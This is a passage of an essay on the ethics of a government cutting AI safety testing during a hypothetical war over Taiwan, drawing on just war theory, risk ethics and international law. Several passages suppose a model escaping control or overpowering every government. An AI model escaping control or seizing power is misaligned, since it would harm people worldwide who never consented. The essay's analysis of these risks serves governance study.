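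Other wartime mistakes lasted longer. British and German scientists both mismeasured graphite and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a nuclear reactor. The Americans told the British about the error, but nobody told the Germans, who kept relying on heavy water from a single plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. For about two years the Americans planned a uranium bomb that would have fizzled, until the British corrected them. Soviet scientists discovered a mistake in their reactor design only by spying on the Americans.

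Open science is slow too, but it lets outsiders find mistakes. In 1999 physicists reviewed the danger that a new collider at Brookhaven, New York, might produce a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. According to Kent, they first wrote that even a limit on the risk of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the claim after he criticized it. Other physicists had put the risk below two in 100 million, which still allows for 120 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues add that the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another flaw in the safety argument. The flaw turned out not to matter much, but outsiders could not have found it if the report had been secret.

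A government at war has good reasons to keep its best AI model secret. Spies may have helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb one or two years sooner, and an enemy who learned how a model worked could look for ways to attack it. But a government can keep a model secret and still have people who didn't build it check it. Ord suggests that the bomb project could have had one separate team repeat the ignition calculations and another make the strongest possible case against going ahead. In the Taiwan example, the United States could give a cleared team from an ally such as Britain the same two weeks with the model. If the two teams worked at the same time, the extra check would cause very little delay.

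### Who should set the limit

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis, thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use his work to criticize how governments and companies handle AI. They point out that there are no agreed limits on the risk from AI systems, and argue that technologists have set looser standards of their own, citing an arms race with China as justification. They consider talk of existential risk speculative and think it has helped weaken ordinary safety engineering. But someone who takes existential risk seriously has even more reason to want an agreed limit.

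Other dangerous technologies have set limits on risk. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight for aircraft and less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year for nuclear reactors. Kent wants governments to agree on acceptable limits for global catastrophes well before anyone proposes a risky project, and to involve experts who have no stake in it. He was writing about physics experiments, which can be postponed. Such experts would be harder to find in a war, since almost everyone in the country would have a stake in it.

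Even leaders who care about the whole world may conclude that their own country should decide. Compton asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, whether he would put the welfare of the United States above mankind's. Groves replied, according to Compton's memoir as quoted in CERN Courier, that mankind must come first, but he challenged Compton to name an agency that could do more for it than the United States. A Chinese general could sincerely make the same argument about China.

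If each country can decide for itself whether to release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Suppose five governments each study a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one will release it is about 41%. Ord describes a simple remedy in which everyone pools their estimates and follows the middle one, or votes.

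Fermi, Szilard and Teller did this in March 1939, when they met in New York to decide whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but he accepted the decision of the other two, who were against it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which had not taken part in the vote, published its own work even though Szilard had asked them not to.

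## The people who would bear the risk without choosing it

A government that thinks losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as defeat could accept about a 1% chance of losing control to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points. About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, so a 1% chance of human extinction means 83 million expected deaths. About 340 million people live in the United States, 1.4 billion in China and 23 million in Taiwan. People in the rest of the world account for about 65 million of the expected deaths, comparable to the death toll of the Second World War.

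There would still be a 99% chance that nobody died in an AI accident. But nearly four-fifths of the risk would fall on people outside the United States, China and Taiwan. Most of the rest would fall on civilians in those three places, who would have no say in a secret decision.

The gamble looks much worse when everyone's losses count equally than it does from the national standpoint. There is also the question of whether a government may impose such a danger on outsiders at all.

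### The rules that protect civilians and neutrals

Just war theory concerns when countries may go to war and how they may fight. Its rule of discrimination forbids soldiers from deliberately attacking civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the unintended harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Necessity requires soldiers to choose the less harmful way of reaching a goal, unless doing so would place an unreasonable extra burden on them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who explains these rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that international law also requires armed forces to take "all feasible precautions" to minimize accidental harm to civilians, though he says people largely ignore this requirement.

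Neutral countries have further protection because their territory is "inviolable" under the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907). Walzer (1977) gives a moral reason for this in *Just and Unjust Wars*. A state that joins a war condemns some of its own citizens to death, and people who have stayed out are entitled not to have that forced on them.

Germany invaded neutral Belgium in August 1914 to attack France. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg admitted to parliament that this was wrong but said that "necessity knows no law". He promised to make good the damage once Germany had achieved its military aims. Walzer replies that leaders who plead necessity usually mean only that an action would improve their odds. Germany also could not make good the deaths of Belgian soldiers, and a government that lost control of its AI could not even promise to repair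 the damage.

Countries with a better cause have put neutral countries at risk too. In April 1940 Britain mined the coastal waters of neutral Norway to stop ships carrying iron ore to Germany. German forces, which had already sailed, invaded the next day. Walzer points out that Germany kept its ore supply for the rest of the war, as it would have if Britain had respected Norway's neutrality.

### Why armies may harm civilians by accident

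No army could fight if it had to be certain of harming no civilians. Medieval Catholic thinkers developed the doctrine of double effect to deal with this problem. Under the doctrine, a soldier may do something that he foresees will kill civilians if it is a legitimate act of war and its direct effect, such as the destruction of an arms depot, is acceptable. He must not aim at the civilian deaths or use them as a means, and the good he achieves must be large enough to compensate for them.

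A government that cuts safety work has no trouble meeting the condition about aims, because it doesn't want its model to escape and an escape wouldn't help it win.

Walzer thinks the traditional doctrine is too lenient toward soldiers. He describes Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who threw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted first in case there were civilians inside, although any Germans might have come out shooting. At one cellar, he and another man had shouted twice and were about to pull the pins when a young woman answered. Her family was with her. Walzer concludes that soldiers must try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept some danger to themselves in doing so.

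Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, described shouting into cellars before bombing them, in case civilians were inside. Shouting could warn enemy soldiers, but at one cellar a woman answered just before he would have thrown his bomb. AI safety work is similar. It takes time and may help the enemy, but it can reveal that going ahead would kill people who have nothing to do with the fighting. A government that skips it protects its own forces by putting civilians at risk.

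A general could reply that Walzer doesn't ask soldiers to accept so much danger that their operation would almost certainly fail. Walzer also compares war to an emergency at home. Residents have a right to strict safety standards when a gas company works under their street, but the company may relax those standards to prevent an explosion on the next street. The general might say that a government may also relax its standards if three months of testing would guarantee defeat.

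But Walzer adds that an operation can be disproportionate even when soldiers have taken every care, and that they must then call it off. Even if defeat would kill all 23 million people in Taiwan, which is far too pessimistic, raising the chance of victory by ten percentage points would save 2.3 million lives in expectation, while a 1% chance of extinction would kill 83 million in expectation. For the expected lives saved to exceed the expected deaths, the added risk of extinction would have to be below about one in 3,600.

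The permission to harm civilians by accident also assumes that the harm is limited and tied to a particular military aim. Lawyers weigh the harm to civilians against the "concrete and direct" military advantage of an attack. A commander can estimate how many people live near an arms depot and what destroying it would achieve. Connecting a model to military networks isn't an attack on any particular target, and most of the people it endangers live far from any target. It is unclear whether a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as harm that a commander expects. A lawyer might therefore find no rule that clearly forbids taking this risk, but only because the people who wrote the rules had smaller accidents in mind.

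### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer also made the best-known argument for overriding the protection of civilians. He allows it only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill, who used it about Britain's situation in 1939. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", so an ordinary defeat is not enough, however close it is.

His example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, bombers were almost the only means Britain had of attacking Germany. The government first told crews to aim at military targets, but late that year it ordered them to aim at city centers. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so crews had little hope of hitting a single factory.

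Walzer thinks a Nazi victory was so close and would have been so terrible that British leaders could justify killing innocent people, if they had first looked hard for another way. He describes this as wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". He also thinks the victims keep their rights, and that leaders who override those rights must accept the guilt.

Walzer thinks Britain's emergency was over by the summer of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany. But the bombing of Germany went on for almost three more years, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans he counts as its victims died after that justification was gone. An emergency exception for AI could outlast its emergency in the same way. It might also be harder to end than the bombing, which Churchill could have stopped on any day.

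Many philosophers reject the supreme emergency exception or want to narrow it. Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists consider the protection of civilians absolute. Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether a country's enemies could use the same argument. German leaders in 1945 could have said that their country faced destruction, although they could have ended that danger by surrendering.

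Critics also accuse Walzer of inconsistency, because he condemns terrorism while excusing a government that bombs civilians to frighten them. Lund (2011) defends him in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, arguing that the exception is very narrow and fits the value Walzer places on political communities.

In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu objects that Walzer applies the idea of supreme emergency only to intentional killing. Neu thinks leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something that they foresee will kill innocent people. If Neu is right, a government can't avoid the hard moral question by saying that it never meant its AI model to escape.

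### Whether a war over Taiwan would qualify

The danger to Taiwan could certainly be imminent, since its government might have only days or weeks once Chinese troops had landed. It is less clear whether the danger would be terrible enough. Walzer is inclined, with some hesitation, to let a single nation use the exception if it faces enslavement or extermination. Chinese rule would be very bad for Taiwan, but far less bad than what the Nazis did to the peoples they conquered. Still, Walzer calls the survival and freedom of political communities "the highest values of international society", so a Taiwanese government could make a serious case that the exception applies.

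The United States could not make that case for itself, because it would survive the defeat. It might act on Taiwan's behalf, but officials would have to show that they had no other reasonable way to save the island, which they could hardly do if they hadn't tried letting analysts use the model on isolated computers. China would have the weakest claim, since it could end the emergency by calling off its invasion.

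Even a genuine emergency would not justify a large risk of losing control of AI, because a government would be risking an immeasurable evil to prevent a more limited one. Walzer lets leaders override some people's rights because the destruction of a whole community is so terrible. An AI system that overpowered every government would destroy every such community, including Taiwan's. The British bombing killed many Germans, but it did not threaten to destroy Britain or the rest of the world.

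A very small risk might still be acceptable. Suppose there are 200 countries and losing any one of them would be equally bad. Raising the chance of saving Taiwan by ten percentage points is then worth a tenth of a country, so the government could accept at most a 0.05% chance of losing all 200. Walzer distrusts such arithmetic, and it is too crude to guide a real decision. But it suggests that even a generous version of the exception would not cover a 1% risk.

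Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent, and he reluctantly defended nuclear deterrence even though it could end in the destruction of both sides "and possibly of everyone else too". He defended the threat because it might stop anyone from using the weapons. A government could cite this as a precedent for secretly cutting safety work, but his reason would not apply, because a secret cut deters nobody and makes the catastrophe more likely.

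### Whether a small risk wrongs anyone

Most people think they have a right not to be killed. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of being killed would still violate that right. If any chance did, nobody could drive through a town without the permission of everyone who lived there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, Sven Ove Hansson suggests that people have a right not to be exposed to danger, but that other considerations can override it. One such consideration is fair exchange. Neighbors who drive endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to drive.

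An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is also about 1%, so people do accept risks of this size, but they get decades of travel in return. A nurse in Kenya would get very little from an American victory in a war over Taiwan, and she has no similar power to endanger Americans.

Compensation can make an unfair risk easier to justify. On April 1, 1944, American bombers hit the neutral Swiss town of Schaffhausen by mistake and killed 40 people. By October the United States had paid $4 million. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A government could pay people in advance, but if each person outside the United States, China and Taiwan wanted $10,000 for accepting a 1% chance of death, the bill would be $65 trillion, about twice what the American economy produces in a year.

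Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because a single refusal could block almost anything. Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they did not know who they were going to be. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, each person has an equal chance of being anyone. Someone in that position would have about a 0.3% chance of being Taiwanese, so raising the chance of victory by ten percentage points would give her only about a 0.03% chance of being saved from a Chinese takeover. In return, she would face a 1% chance of death. Even if she also had a small chance of being an American with something to gain, she would almost certainly refuse.

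Hansson reasonably doubts that this thought experiment helps with real risks, because real people know who they are and are unsure about other things. But people who know they live in Kenya have even less reason to accept the gamble.

### Lazar on risky killing

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong the more likely the death was when the killer acted. He imagines two cases in which Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In the first, someone has checked the building, and there is a 1% chance that anybody is there. In the second, Allie hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80%. Lazar thinks Allie shows Bruce much less respect in the second case and leaves his survival more to luck.

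Lazar also works out how much Allie's choice implies she values an innocent person's life. If she goes ahead at an 80% risk, she values it at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At a 1% risk, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. By the same reasoning, a cabinet that accepts a 1% chance of extinction to improve its chance of winning by ten percentage points values everyone's survival at no more than about ten times as much as avoiding defeat, a valuation few officials would defend to people in India or Nigeria.

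On Lazar's view, a catastrophe that followed a 1% gamble would wrong each victim less than one that followed an 80% gamble. But Allie's 1% estimate came after a check, and a government that cuts its testing skips part of that check. Lazar measures risk by what the person taking it sincerely and sanely believes, so officials might keep their estimate low by not investigating. A good rule should also count it against them if they turned down a chance to find out the risk.

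Walzer thought one argument for the 2003 invasion of Iraq worked only if its supporters were optimistic about how much harm the war would do, and he replied that "we are not allowed that kind of optimism" when we impose the risks on other people. By the same reasoning, a cabinet with a range of estimates of the danger from its AI model should not choose the lowest.

Lazar (2015) argues that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers because a civilian is much more likely to be innocent. Benbaji, in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, objects that this argument gives civilians less robust protection than Lazar promises. Tadros, in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, doubts that killing civilians is generally worse, and prefers a principle that covers only intentional killing by people with just aims. These disagreements matter less for a worldwide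 AI catastrophe, because nobody disputes that nearly all the victims would be innocent.

Probability may not be the only thing that makes a risk wrong. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) links risk to what would be normal in the circumstances. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need some special explanation. A model's escape would need more explanation after months of careful testing than if the government had skipped the tests, because the lack of testing would already explain much of what went wrong.

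### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and they can't consent or be compensated. Philosophers disagree about how much this adds to the harm. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality concerns making people happy and gives us no reason to create additional happy people. On that view, preventing someone from ever existing wrongs nobody, and the harm of extinction falls mainly on people already alive.

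In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity and one that killed everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time.

Narveson's view is less reassuring if an AI system took power and left people alive, because future people would then exist and suffer under it. Even someone who cares only about actual people would have to count them. They would also suffer under a permanent dictatorship if defeat led to one, so their interests don't always favor caution. A government can recognize that a 1% risk is serious without settling this argument, because the 83 million expected deaths are all among people already alive.

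### When bystanders might favor the gamble

Holding back can also endanger bystanders. If releasing an American model early did stop China from releasing a much more dangerous one, the nurse in Kenya would be safer and would have good reason to agree to the early release.

Many people also think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. If they are right, Washington would be more to blame for a catastrophe caused by its own model than for one caused by China's. That is a good reason for restraint when the two dangers are about equal, but a poor reason to allow a much larger danger just to avoid causing a disaster oneself.

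Neutral countries may also care who wins. When President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war in 1917, he said neutrality was no longer feasible or desirable when the peace of the world and the freedom of its peoples were involved. Walzer takes this argument seriously because he thinks a country's right to stay out of other people's quarrels doesn't extend to letting them die on its behalf. But he thinks such arguments often depend on exaggerated fears. Looking back, he finds it strange that anyone thought the outcome of the First World War could threaten freedom everywhere.

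South Korea would have more at stake than most countries because it is close to Taiwan and depends on American protection. It has about 52 million people, so a 1% chance of extinction means 520,000 expected deaths there. A ten-point better chance of an American victory would be worth that only if South Koreans thought Taiwan's fall was as bad as about five million of their own deaths. They might reasonably accept a much smaller risk. The United States could ask South Korea and Japan in advance how much danger they would tolerate, but their agreement would not bind people in India or Brazil.

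### What international law requires

International judges have come closest to this question in the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion* (1996) on nuclear weapons. They found that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split evenly, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

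*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) called this finding "unsustainable" under existing law. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* asked which should give way if a state could not defend itself without endangering the survival of the human species. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* includes an appendix on the danger to neutral states.

The possibility the judges left open would not help the United States much in a war over Taiwan, because the survival of the United States would not be at stake. Taiwan would have a stronger case, but most governments do not recognize it as a state.

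Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against a threat of irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. They see a gap in current rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires ways of safely switching off certain systems but does not directly address extinction.

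The argument is plausible but has difficulties even in peacetime. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States denies that the treaty binds it outside its territory.

War makes the argument harder to apply. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The judges said in their 1996 opinion that the right to life continues to apply in wartime, but that the law of war determines which killings violate it. A lawyer who started from the right to life would therefore return to proportionality and precautions, which fit this danger badly.

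A newer opinion from the same court, issued in July 2025, may help. The court found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, including harm that reaches other countries, and a lawyer could argue that a similar duty applies to dangerous AI. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, led the campaign that brought the climate question to the court. Countries with no frontier AI of their own could likewise seek an opinion on AI before any war began, although it would not bind the United States or China.
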